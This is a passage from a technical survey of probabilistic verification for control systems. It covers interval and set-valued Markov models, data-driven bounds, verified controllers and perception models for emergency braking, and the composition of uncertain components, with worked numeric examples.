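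Engineers can use fewer cells by splitting only those that matter. Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, start from a coarse grid, compare the best and worst cases along the likely trajectories, and split the cells that contribute most to the difference. In one test, they looked for the starting points from which a two-dimensional switch with two stable states has at least an 80% chance of staying in a certain region for at least two more steps whenever it enters. After 12 rounds and just under two hours, the method had 3,531 cells and had answered this for at least 87% of the area. Their earlier method, which split every undecided cell, had answered it for only 79% after almost three hours.

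Splitting a cell can temporarily make the bounds worse. On the line from the earlier example, the probability of staying in the cell from 0.2 to 0.4 is at most 0.683. If the cell is split at 0.3, the probability of staying in the lower half is at most 0.383, and the probability of moving from there to the upper half is at most 0.341. These add up to 0.724, which is larger than 0.683 because the two maxima occur at different starting points, 0.25 and 0.3. Dutreix and Coogan explain that the undecided area may therefore grow in some rounds, although it shrinks to nothing in the limit. An engineer can keep the better of the old and new bounds for each starting point, since both are sound.

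### Tighter sets than intervals

The same problem occurs on any grid, since intervals allow combinations of probabilities that no single starting point produces. Gracia and Lahijanian reduce it by replacing the intervals with sets that keep more information about the noise.

In one of their examples, the noise has five equally likely pieces. From a given cell, the first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. An interval model gives cells 1 and 6 the interval [0, 0.2] and the others [0, 0.4]. Nature can then choose the probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0). The real system can't have these probabilities, because the fifth piece alone gives cells 5 and 6 a combined probability of at least 0.2.

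Suppose the risks of a later accident from the six cells are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The interval model's bound is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48.

A two-layer interval model also bounds the probability of each block of cells. With blocks {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, the bound falls to 0.42. Gracia and Lahijanian generalise this to multi-interval models, whose blocks may overlap.

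Their other proposal, the set-valued MDP, keeps each piece's probability of 0.2 fixed and lets nature choose only which of its two cells each piece leads to. The worst choices are cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the bound is the average of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which is 0.40. This bound is sound because the noise falls in each piece with the stated probability and the next state is in one of the listed cells. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of states and noise, a set-valued model is at least as tight as any multi-interval model, whatever blocks the multi-interval model uses. The calculation is also simple, since it only requires finding the worst cell for each piece of noise and averaging the values. Multi-interval models generally require a linear program for every state and action at every step.

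They tested the models on the heating system and on two versions of a unicycle, a simple wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds, and the total time to build and solve each model.

| Benchmark | States | Gap, intervals | Gap, set-valued | Minutes, intervals | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D unicycle, coarse grid | 901 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
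| 2D unicycle, fine grid | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| 3D unicycle, 101 noise pieces | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13.3 | 27.9 |
| Heating, four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

The set-valued model has the smaller gap in every row, but it isn't always faster. In two dimensions, it reached a gap of 0.033 in under two minutes with 2,026 states, making it both more precise and faster than the interval model with 5,626 states. In higher dimensions, each piece of noise can lead to more cells, which slows the calculation. For four rooms, the set-valued model also used 0.54 GB of memory, compared with 0.20 GB. The multi-interval model did not finish within six hours on two of the three versions of the 3D unicycle.

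For the 3D unicycle, the guaranteed probability of success, averaged over 100 randomly chosen cells, rose from 0.479 to 0.707 with the better model. In simulations, the controllers succeeded about 88% and 91% of the time, so even the better model's guarantee is well below the simulated success rate.

### Intervals from sampled data

When the dynamics are unknown, engineers can estimate the intervals from observed transitions. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires only noisy observations and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. This constant limits how far apart two next states can be, relative to the distance between their starting points, when the action and the noise are the same.

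Suppose the constant is 1 and someone observes a move from 0.25 to 0.33. With the same noise, every other point in the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 would have landed within 0.05 of 0.33, which is between 0.28 and 0.38. This range overlaps two cells but lies inside neither, so the observation counts towards the upper bounds of both cells and the lower bound of neither. A statistical margin then allows for the limited number of samples.

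*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) compares this case with an easier one, in which the dynamics are linear and known and only the noise distribution is unknown. In the linear case, with enough samples, every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero, and the paper calls such a model stable. In the nonlinear case, the model is unstable if some transitions have a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound. This can happen when a range doesn't fit inside any cell, as with the unicycle. With a constant of 1 and equal cells, the range is always at least as wide as a cell, and a finer grid shrinks both in proportion.

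Whether a lower bound is positive or zero matters most when there is no time limit. If a robot tries repeatedly to leave a room and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 0.2, it is certain to get out eventually. If the interval is [0, 0.2], nature can choose 0 every time, so the guaranteed probability of ever leaving is 0. Over ten attempts, the guaranteed probabilities are closer, about 0.096 and 0. Bahmani and colleagues show that an ordinary MDP analysis can determine which outcomes are certain in a stable model, whereas an unstable model requires a game against nature. They stress that stability depends on the intervals, not on whether the dynamics are linear.

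A stable model is safe to use only if the transitions it rules out are impossible. Data alone can't show this, since an event that never occurred in 1,000 samples may still have a probability of 0.001.

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that builds interval and two-layer models from a simulator and a Lipschitz constant. The blocks in a two-layer model help because a range too wide for one cell may fit inside a block. The tool reports a lower bound and a confidence level, such as 95%, which is the minimum probability of drawing a data set that leads to a correct bound. The guarantee applies to the simulated system and fails if the true Lipschitz constant is higher than the one supplied.

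High confidence in a large model requires a lot of data. A model with 1,000 states and one action has two million bounds. If the analyst divides a 5% chance of error equally among them, each can have at most a 0.000000025 probability of being wrong. With 1,000 samples from a cell and no observed accident, the upper bound on the accident probability is 0.017 per step, or about 0.16 over ten steps. With 100,000 samples per cell and still no accident, the ten-step bound falls to about 0.002.

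Treating each coordinate separately reduces storage. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of each coordinate's next range instead of each next cell. With κ ranges per coordinate and n coordinates, an ordinary interval model stores 2κ²ⁿ numbers per action, and theirs stores 2nκⁿ⁺¹. For 12 ranges and four coordinates, that is about 860 million compared with 2 million. In their experiments, the guaranteed probabilities were up to 25 percentage points higher than those of an ordinary interval model built from the same data, and their models used up to 23 times less memory. The method requires the noise in each coordinate to be independent of the noise in the others. If the same gust of wind pushes a drone both sideways and upwards, the true distribution may lie outside the model's credal set, and the bound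 may be false.

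## Adding a verified controller

An engineer can use an interval model to design a controller or to check an existing one. Either way, a safety guarantee has to hold for one particular controller under every model in the credal set, and it is easy to prove something weaker by accident.

### One controller for every model

Suppose there are two candidate models and two actions. Action a is safe only in model 1, and action b is safe only in model 2. Each model therefore has a safe controller, but nobody knows which model is true. A controller that takes a with probability q, and b otherwise, causes harm with probability 1 − q in model 1 and q in model 2. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/2, so the best single policy is a coin toss, with a worst-case probability of harm of 0.5.

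Write h(π, M) for the probability of harm under policy π in model M. In this example,

max over M of min over π of h(π, M) = 0, but

min over π of max over M of h(π, M) = 0.5.

The first expression lets the policy depend on the true model, so it is never larger than the second. Only the second describes what a real controller can guarantee. An engineer who optimises a separate controller for each model and reports the worst result may therefore understate the risk.

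Choosing the action by coin toss helps only if the model is fixed before the toss. In an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), the worst-case transition probabilities can depend on the action chosen, so the upper bound on the probability of harm rises to 1.

If one model is true throughout, a controller may also learn which one it is, as in Grand-Clément's example of the good and bad states. Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs, which are finite sets of MDPs that share states and actions. Only one MDP in the set is real. The best policies for these sets can require randomness and memory, but a policy that learns is still a single controller, fixed in advance.

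Another similar-sounding problem, parameter synthesis, is to determine whether some values of the unknown probabilities make every policy meet the specification. A positive answer shows that a favourable model exists, but doesn't guarantee that the real system will meet the specification.

### Keeping the controller's choices apart from nature's

When engineers merge many states of a large MDP into one block, the smaller model leaves open both which action to take and which of the merged states the system is in. *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, separates these two choices by assigning them to different players in a game. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), a paper on software that uses this method, explains that treating them as one kind of choice makes the bounds very loose.

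Suppose a block contains two states, with these probabilities of a crash:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Pooling all four options in the model establishes only that the crash probability is between 0.1 and 0.6, whatever the controller does. A good controller can't guarantee a risk of 0.1, because in the game it picks only the action, while the other player picks the state. A careful controller takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, so the lowest achievable risk is between 0.1 and 0.3. The worst possible controller has a risk between 0.5 and 0.6.

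*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) obtains these four numbers from four games with the same moves. The players oppose each other in two of the games and cooperate in the other two. The game for certifying that a good controller exists is the one in which the controller minimises the probability of an accident and its opponent maximises it, which gives 0.3 in the example. Kattenbelt (2010), in *Automated Quantitative Software Verification*, applied such games to real network programs of about 1,000 lines of C. Two 32-bit variables alone give a program 2⁶⁴ possible states, too many to check one by one. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still uses the method, adding action labels to the game so that its solution also yields a policy.

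In these games, the controller moves after its opponent has picked the state, which suits a controller that observes the exact state. The grid controllers in the previous section observe only the cell and take the same action everywhere in it. If the block in the table were such a cell, action a would risk 0.6 and action b would risk 0.5, so the best guarantee would be 0.5 instead of 0.3. Dutreix, Huh and Coogan (2020) design controllers for this situation in *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives*, choosing each cell's action against the worst case over the transition intervals.

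Once the controller is fixed, every remaining choice can count against the safety claim, and the analysis can give them all to nature.

### Safety under an assumption

Many proofs about controllers show, without using probabilities, that the system stays safe in every run in which some assumption A holds throughout. For example, a proof might show that a braking controller always stops a car in time if the obstacle detector works in every frame.

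Such a proof combines easily with a credal set. Every run that satisfies A is safe, so the safe runs include all the runs in which A holds, and no distribution can give the larger set a lower probability. If the true distribution P* of the closed loop is in the credal set, then

lower probability of A ≤ P*(A) ≤ P*(safe).

If the lower probability of A is 0.98, the system is safe with probability at least 0.98. Under the membership assumption, the true probability of A is at least 0.98, and the system is safe whenever A holds if the proof is correct for the controller and vehicle actually in use. Neither step requires independence. If the proof leaves a probability of at most ε that A holds and the system still fails, the guaranteed probability of safety is the lower probability of A minus ε.

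The safety guarantee depends heavily on the choice of A. Suppose the detector has to work in 30 successive frames and, whatever has happened before, misses the obstacle with probability at most 0.01 in each. The lower probability that it never misses is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Now suppose someone proves that the car also stops in time if the detector never misses four frames in a row. A run of four misses could start at any of 27 frames, each with probability at most 0.01⁴, so the new assumption fails with probability below 0.0000003. This proof about the controller is harder, but it raises the guaranteed probability of stopping in time from about 0.74 to over 0.9999997 with the same detector.

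### Which trajectories to measure

The probability of A has to be its probability under this controller, because the controller influences which states the system visits, and sensors work better in some states than in others.

Suppose a camera system misjudges the car's position in 1% of frames when the car is in the middle of its lane and in 20% when it is near the edge. If a human driver is near the edge 5% of the time, the data collected will have an overall error rate of about 2%. The error rate would rise to 10.5% under a new controller that is near the edge half the time. One error can also lead to another, since a wrong estimate may cause the controller to steer towards the edge, where errors are more likely.

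*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calls this control-based shift and handles it by estimating a separate error rate for each state. In the example, the new controller changes how often the car is near the edge, but the rates of 1% and 20% stay the same. The recursion then works out how often the closed loop visits each state. A single error rate averaged over the whole data set would not protect against this shift. The paper distinguishes it from deployment shift, in which the error rates for individual states change, for instance because the weather is different. Separate estimates do not help there, and the intervals have to be wide enough to include the new rates.

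The analysis can proceed forwards in time because whether the detector works at a given step depends only on what has happened up to that step. This resolves the apparent circularity that arises because the controller's proof relies on A and the probability of A depends on the controller.

### Emergency braking with a learned detector

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this kind of analysis for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. At each step, a neural network reports whether it sees the obstacle. If it does, the controller calculates the time to collision and a warning index, which compares the distance left with the distance needed to brake. It then brakes fully, lightly or not at all, depending on whether both, one or neither of these values has fallen below its threshold. If the network doesn't see the obstacle,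 the car doesn't brake. A run is safe if the car stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

They split the closed loop into two models. The controller-plant model covers the braking rule and the motion of the car. For each cell of positions and speeds, it lists every cell that the car might enter next after a detection, and every cell that it might enter after a miss. It contains no probabilities. The perception model divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and gives each bin an interval for the probability of detection. Building these intervals takes three steps:

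1. Divide the range of distances into bins.
2. Count the frames in each bin and the detections among them, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection rate.
3. Widen the interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin.

For independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval has at least its stated coverage. Given k detections in n frames and an error level α, its lower end is the detection probability at which k or more detections would occur with probability α/2. Its upper end is the detection probability at which k or fewer would occur with probability α/2. The interval turns data into a credal set, and the membership assumption becomes a statistical claim that can be false if the sample happens to be unrepresentative.

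This could happen in any bin, so Cleaveland and colleagues divide the permitted error α equally among the bins, as the analyst did in the previous section. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is α, even if the errors in different bins are related. Dividing α often raises the limits only modestly. If the network detects the obstacle in all of 1,000 frames, the 95% interval for the miss probability has an upper limit of 0.37%. To keep 95% confidence across 50 bins, each interval needs 99.9% confidence, which raises the limit to 0.76%.

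The third step is necessary because the data in a bin give only an average detection probability. In Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic test, the detection probability at distance x metres is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), which falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.50 at 35. The average over a bin covering that range is therefore too high for a car at 35 metres. To correct for this, they fit a logistic curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across each bin, and widen the bin's confidence interval by that amount, δ, at both ends. Here δ would be about 0.12. For a bin from 34 to 35 metres, it would be only 0.025, but narrower bins contain fewer frames, so their confidence intervals are wider.

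The two models then run together. Suppose the detection probability in some state is between 0.6 and 0.8. After a detection, the car may enter either of two cells, where the probability of a later collision is at most 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. After a miss, it enters a cell where that probability is at most 0.5. The worst case combines the lowest detection probability with the worse of the two cells, so the probability of a collision is at most 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32.

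The theorem for the composed model states that the real probability of safety lies between the model's minimum and maximum. Its proof first supposes that every interval contains the true detection probabilities for its bin. From any real position and speed, the car then moves to one state after a detection and to another after a miss. The controller-plant model lists the cells that contain these two states, and the perception model allows their true probabilities. The true distribution over the next cell is therefore in the credal set at every step, as the recursion requires. The union bound supplies the confidence of 1 − α, which the printed theorem leaves out. (The last line of the printed proof adds up the bins' success probabilities instead of their failure probabilities, but the correct calculation appears earlier in the paper.)

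Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method with the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator. To build the perception model, they collected 181,000 frames from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres from the obstacle. To check the bounds, they made 500 separate runs with the braking system active, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these, which gives a 95% confidence interval of [0.62, 0.70] for the probability of a collision from this starting point.

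The table shows when each method's range contained the safety probability measured in simulation.

| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, widened | Every bin width | Every bin width |
| Confidence intervals, not widened | Very narrow bins only | Narrow bins only |
| Observed rates without intervals | Much like the row above, with narrower ranges | Never |
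| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Almost the same range as with the true detection probabilities | Not for narrow bins |

The logistic curve did well in the synthetic test because the true detection probability was itself a logistic function. The full method's ranges were very wide for large bins. In the synthetic test, 70% of the widening would have been enough.

### Do the premises hold?

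The widening step assumes that the true detection probability changes across a bin by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues state this assumption, report that it largely held in their tests, and leave the theory to future work. A logistic curve in one variable either rises or falls throughout, so it can't represent a local dip. Suppose the network detects the obstacle with probability 0.9 over most of a 5-metre bin, but only 0.5 over half a metre where the obstacle blends into the background. The average is 0.86. If the fitted curve changes by 0.05 across the bin, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.91, plus a statistical margin, and doesn't include 0.5. The CARLA results give some reason for concern, since the curve's confidence intervals failed there for narrow bins.

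The confidence intervals also treat frames as independent. The 181,000 frames come from 500 runs, so each run supplied about 360, or one every 0.6 metres, and successive frames look similar. A 5-metre bin contains about 4,300 frames, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.015 for a detection rate near one half. If the frames from one run in one bin all succeed or fail together, the bin has only 500 independent observations, and the margin should be about 0.044. Using one frame per run in each bin would avoid the problem but would widen the intervals.

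Dependence during deployment can make the bound much less accurate. Suppose fog blinds the detector in 10% of runs and the detector never misses in the rest. The detection rate is then 0.9 in every bin, and with enough data the interval might be [0.88, 0.92]. If three misses in a row cause a collision, the model's upper bound is 0.12³, or about 0.0017. The real risk is 0.1, nearly 60 times higher. The bound is false even though every interval contains the correct rate for its bin, because after one miss the true probability of another is 1, while the model allows at most 0.12. As with brake wear in the section on trajectories, the engineer has to widen the intervals or add fog to the state.

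Detection errors can depend on factors outside the modelled state, such as fog. The CARLA perception model uses only distance. Its data come from a car moving steadily at 6 metres per second towards a red Toyota Prius. The test car approached at 20 metres per second and braked, which on a real car tilts the camera. The simulated collision rate stayed within the bounds despite the change of speed. This is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the bounds would hold in rain or with a different obstacle.

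### Confidence in the data and probability over runs

A bound built from data has two levels of probability. Let p be the safety probability that the worst-case analysis guarantees. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, state the guarantee in this form:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (safe) ≥ p ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is about the next run of the system. The outer one is the confidence level from the previous section, which concerns the data.

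The two kinds of failure have different consequences. Suppose 10,000 cars use the same certified system, with p = 0.99 for one journey and α = 0.05. If the intervals are right, the expected number of accidents when each car makes one journey is at most 100. If the intervals are wrong, the bound is false for all 10,000 cars, and more journeys do not average out the error.

If the intervals for separate parts of the system contain the true detection rates, they do so for every controller that leaves those rates unchanged. An engineer can therefore analyse a hundred controllers with the same perception model and certify the best one, still with confidence 1 − α. Running a separate test on each controller and choosing the one with the best 95% interval would not be valid, because some of the hundred intervals are probably wrong and choosing the best tends to select one that is too optimistic.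 Collecting fresh data whenever the bound is disappointing and reporting only the best result is invalid for the same reason.

Peper and colleagues tested their version on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The interval model guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.58. The vehicle succeeded in every simulation run, giving a 99% confidence interval of 0.995 to 1 for that probability.

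They also added a check for new environments. For each cell, they start with a uniform prior over the possible rates of estimation errors, update it with data from the new environment, and calculate the posterior probability that the new rates lie within the old intervals. The median of these probabilities over all cells was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests with no change, and 0 in ten tests with a large shift in the sensor errors. They left out smaller shifts because it was unclear whether those environments still fitted the model.

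The check is useful as an alarm, but the median is too generous as a confidence level because the safety bound requires the rates to be right in every cell, and a median ignores how bad the worst half of the cells are. Even the minimum, which the paper describes as the conservative choice, can be too high. The waypoint model has 576 cells. If each cell's rates had a 0.99 probability of lying within their intervals, independently of the other cells, the probability that all the cells' rates did so would be about 0.003.

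### Neural networks as controllers

In the braking study, the sensor was a neural network and the controller was a short list of rules. If the controller is also a neural network, someone has to establish what it does at every point in a cell.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) bound the action probabilities of networks that choose actions at random. The network scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. For a given region of states, an optimisation program finds the smallest and largest possible score of each action. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and the other scores are at their minimums.

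Suppose there are two actions, and in some region the first has a score between 1 and 2 and the second a score between 0 and 1. The probability of the first action is then at most e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and at least e/(e + e), or 0.5. These limits become the interval in an IMDP. If an interval is too wide, the method splits the region and tries again. (The printed formula for the upper limit uses one minus the smallest score of each other action, instead of the smallest score itself. That isn't sound: for two actions whose scores are always 0, it gives 0.27 instead of 0.5.)

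For each action, a second calculation finds a region that contains every state the system can reach from the first region. By the theorem, the model's maximum probability of failure within k steps is an upper bound on the real probability from every starting state in the region. The reasoning is the same as for grids, except that the environment is deterministic and the intervals describe the controller's randomness.

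Bacci and Parker analysed three small benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Steps | Lowest bound on failure | Highest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Within each row, the controller and the horizon are the same, and only the shape and number of the regions differ. For the ball, the analysis gave the bound of 0.63 after 30 minutes with rectangular regions, while with octagons it proved in 33 minutes that failure was impossible. The networks had only two hidden layers, with 32 or 64 neurons each, and the number of steps was typically the largest the program could handle in three hours. The analysis also assumes that the controller sees the exact state.

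Peper and colleagues combine a neural controller with an imperfect neural sensor. Their second test is the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another chooses the throttle. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991, but in both starting states they report, the car was already close to the goal and moving fast towards it.

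Their treatment of the controller is also less rigorous than Bacci and Parker's. To find where the car can go from a cell, they run the controller and the dynamics only at the cell's corners. A neural network may output a different action in the middle, just as the probability of staying in a grid cell was highest at its midpoint in the previous section. The model covered all the trajectories they simulated, which is good evidence but not proof that it covers the rest.

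Another approach is to leave the network unverified and check each action before the system carries it out. Scarbro and Mangal build such a filter, called a shield, for systems with known dynamics and an unreliable sensor. The shield keeps a set of beliefs, each a probability distribution over the true state. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β under every belief in the set. The quantifiers are in the same order as at the start of the section, because the same action must meet the threshold under all the beliefs.

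In their worked example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and a similar calculation gives an upper limit of 0.87. An action that is acceptable only in state 1 passes if β is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6.

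The guarantee weakens quickly as the run gets longer. If an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one more step with probability at least γ, the theorem guarantees safety for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, again with a stated confidence in the data. In a simulated aircraft-taxiing task with 20 steps and γ = 1, a β of 0.95 guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.36.

The shield can also block every action, which leaves the system stuck. In a navigation task with 50 states and only three possible sensor readings, the shield failed in 6% of runs and got stuck in 80% at the setting with the fewest failures. A shield that used single estimates instead of intervals failed in 16% and got stuck in 52%.

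## Combining several uncertain components

When an engineer combines an interval model with one fixed controller, only the model is uncertain. Most real systems have several uncertain components. Bounds on each component do not determine the risk of the whole system, because that risk also depends on how the components' failures are related.

Suppose two monitors check the same machine for faults, and each misses a fault with probability at most 0.1. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if both rely on the same temperature sensor, they may miss the same faults, and the probability that both miss can be as high as 0.1. In either case, the probability that at least one misses is at most 0.2.

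### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Let A and B be two events with probabilities a and b. "A and B" can't be more probable than either event alone, so its probability is at most the smaller of a and b. For "A or B", adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so

P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B).

This is at most a + b, and like any probability it is at most 1. Because it is at most 1, the overlap must be at least a + b − 1. Together these facts give

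max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b),

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

These are the Fréchet bounds. They are tight because, if A and B are drawn as segments of lengths a and b on a line of length 1, sliding one segment along the line produces every overlap between the two extremes. When only upper bounds on a and b are known, as for the monitors, they can be substituted directly into the upper formulas, because those formulas never decrease as a or b rises.

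Suppose each monitor misses with probability at most 0.1. If an accident occurs when either of two monitors misses, assuming independence lowers the bound on its probability only from 0.2 to 0.19. If an accident requires every monitor to miss, assuming independence lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.01 with two monitors and to 0.001 with three. Without any assumption about how the misses are related, adding monitors never brings the bound below that of the best single one. Falsely assuming independence is therefore most dangerous in systems that rely on backups.

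Partial knowledge of the dependence gives a bound in between. If the second monitor misses at most 30% of the faults that the first missed, both miss with probability at most 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Engineers can estimate the 30% figure by testing the second monitor on faults the first missed, though they may have few of these.

### Products of interval models

Now suppose two valves open independently, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and an accident happens if exactly one of them opens. If the probabilities are p and q, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

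- both open: pq;
- only the first opens: p(1 − q);
- only the second opens: (1 − p)q;
- neither opens: (1 − p)(1 − q).

Each of the four probabilities ranges from 0.04 to 0.64. An interval model of the pair would keep only these ranges. It would drop the constraint that the probabilities of "both" and "neither" have the same product as those of "only the first" and "only the second". The model would therefore allow 0.04 for "both", 0.04 for "neither" and 0.46 for each of the others, which gives an accident probability of 0.92. The true worst case is 0.68, when one valve has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2.

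The product of two interval models is generally not an interval model. Its interval hull, the smallest interval model that contains it, still gives a sound bound for independent components, because enlarging a credal set never makes a bound false. But the extra distributions in the hull do not protect against correlation. If both valves always open together, with probability 0.8, the true distribution lies outside the hull, because every distribution in the hull gives "both" a probability of at most 0.64.

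Hashemi, Hermanns and Turrini (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, define the product of two IMDPs as such a hull. They list the extreme distributions of each component, multiply every pair, and turn the results back into intervals. To illustrate the last step, they take three distributions over states x, y and z: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). In all three, y is more probable than z, but the resulting intervals also allow (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), where z is more probable than y. They call such additions spurious and prove that a large system can still be simplified piece by piece. If a smaller equivalent model replaces one component, the new product is equivalent to the old one. This result doesn't limit how loose the bounds are. The construction also merges all of a state's actions into one, so it can be used to show that every controller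 is safe but not to design a good one.

Pedersen (2011), in *Specification theories for probabilistic systems*, avoids the loss by using constraint Markov chains, which allow any constraint on the next-state probabilities, not only intervals. The product of two such chains allows exactly the joint distributions obtained by multiplying a distribution that the first chain allows by one that the second allows. *Constraint Markov Chains*, by Pedersen, Benoît Caillaud and four others, shows that polynomial constraints are enough to express products. For the valves, the constraint is that the two multiplied pairs are equal.

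Linear constraints are enough to combine two descriptions of the same component. In the paper's example, customers of a coffee machine order coffee with milk with probability at most 0.5 and black coffee with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The machine works properly only if the combined probability of these orders is between 0.4 and 0.8. Separate intervals would allow a probability of 0.5 for each kind, for a total of 1, but a constraint on the sum rules this out.

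Checking whether one chain with polynomial constraints allows only what another allows can take exponential time. A single step of the backward recursion is simpler. The expected value is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed, so the worst case always occurs when both take extreme values. For the valves, the four pairs of extreme values give 0.32, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.32, so the exact maximum is 0.68. The number of combinations doubles with each additional valve and passes a million at twenty valves.

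All these products assume that the components are independent. *Composition of stochastic transition systems based on spans and couplings* (Gburek, Baier and Klüppelholz, 2016) considers that assumption too rigid for some real systems and combines components through couplings instead. A coupling is any joint distribution that gives each component its own correct distribution. In one coupling of the valves, each opens half the time and the second opens exactly when the first does not, so the upper probability of an accident is 1. Dropping independence weakens the bound but makes it easier to calculate. The constraints are now linear, because they only require the total probability of each valve's opening to lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

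### One unknown or two

Components may also share an unknown quantity, such as the quality of a batch of parts. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows with two short programs why ordinary credal sets handle this badly. Both programs flip a fair coin and draw from an urn of balls marked "true" and "false" in an unknown proportion, and both return red, green or blue.

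The first program draws one ball. If the ball is marked "true", the result is red. Otherwise, the result is green after heads and blue after tails. The second program has a separate urn for each side of the coin, so knowing the ball used after heads doesn't help predict the one used after tails. The table lists the extreme cases.

| Program | Ball used after heads | Ball used after tails | Red | Green | Blue |
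|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One urn | true | the same ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One urn | false | the same ball | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two urns | true | true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two urns | true | false | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two urns | false | true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two urns | false | false | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each program's credal set contains all mixtures of its rows. In a triangle whose corners represent the three colours, the first set is a line segment and the second is a four-sided region that contains the segment.

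The two sets give the same lower and upper probability to every event involving the colours, but they can still give different bounds on the risk of a later accident. Suppose the colours are states of a machine, and the probability of an accident is 0.5 from red, 1 from green and 0 from blue. With one urn, the overall risk is 0.5 whatever the urn contains. With two urns, it can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If the risk must be guaranteed not to exceed 0.6, only the one-urn machine passes.

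Yet a few ordinary rewriting steps turn the first program into the second:

1. Flip the coin before drawing the ball instead of after.
2. Move the draw into the two branches, so that each branch has its own line of code for it.
3. Change the name of the variable in the tails branch from x to y.
4. Move both draws back to the start of the program, where each branch ignores the one it does not need.

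Programmers rely on rules like these all the time. Any theory in which all of them hold must give the two programs the same meaning, so it can't distinguish the line segment from the larger region. The problem starts after the second step, when the code no longer shows whether the two draws come from the same urn.

The usual way of composing convex sets avoids the contradiction by rejecting the first step. It gives the line segment if the draw comes before the coin, and the larger region if the draw comes after, because nature can respond to the coin. The demonic choice in the section on abstract interpretation depended on order in the same way. But two components that run side by side may have no natural order, in which case the bound depends on which one the engineer happened to write down first.

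Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming each unknown. In the first program, both branches draw from an urn called a₁, and renaming a variable doesn't change which urn that is. In the second, the tails branch draws from a₂. The meaning of a program is then a table like the one above, which gives an ordinary probability distribution for each setting of the named unknowns. Components are combined by combining their tables, and the convex set is formed only at the end. All four rewriting rules hold again, as long as each draw keeps its urn's name. They also prove that any theory that ignores more detail than theirs either breaks the rules or treats some programs with different credal sets as the same.

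Their theorem on bounds compares the two methods. Let f be the first component and g the component that receives its output. Let R be the operation that discards the names and keeps only the credal sets. Then

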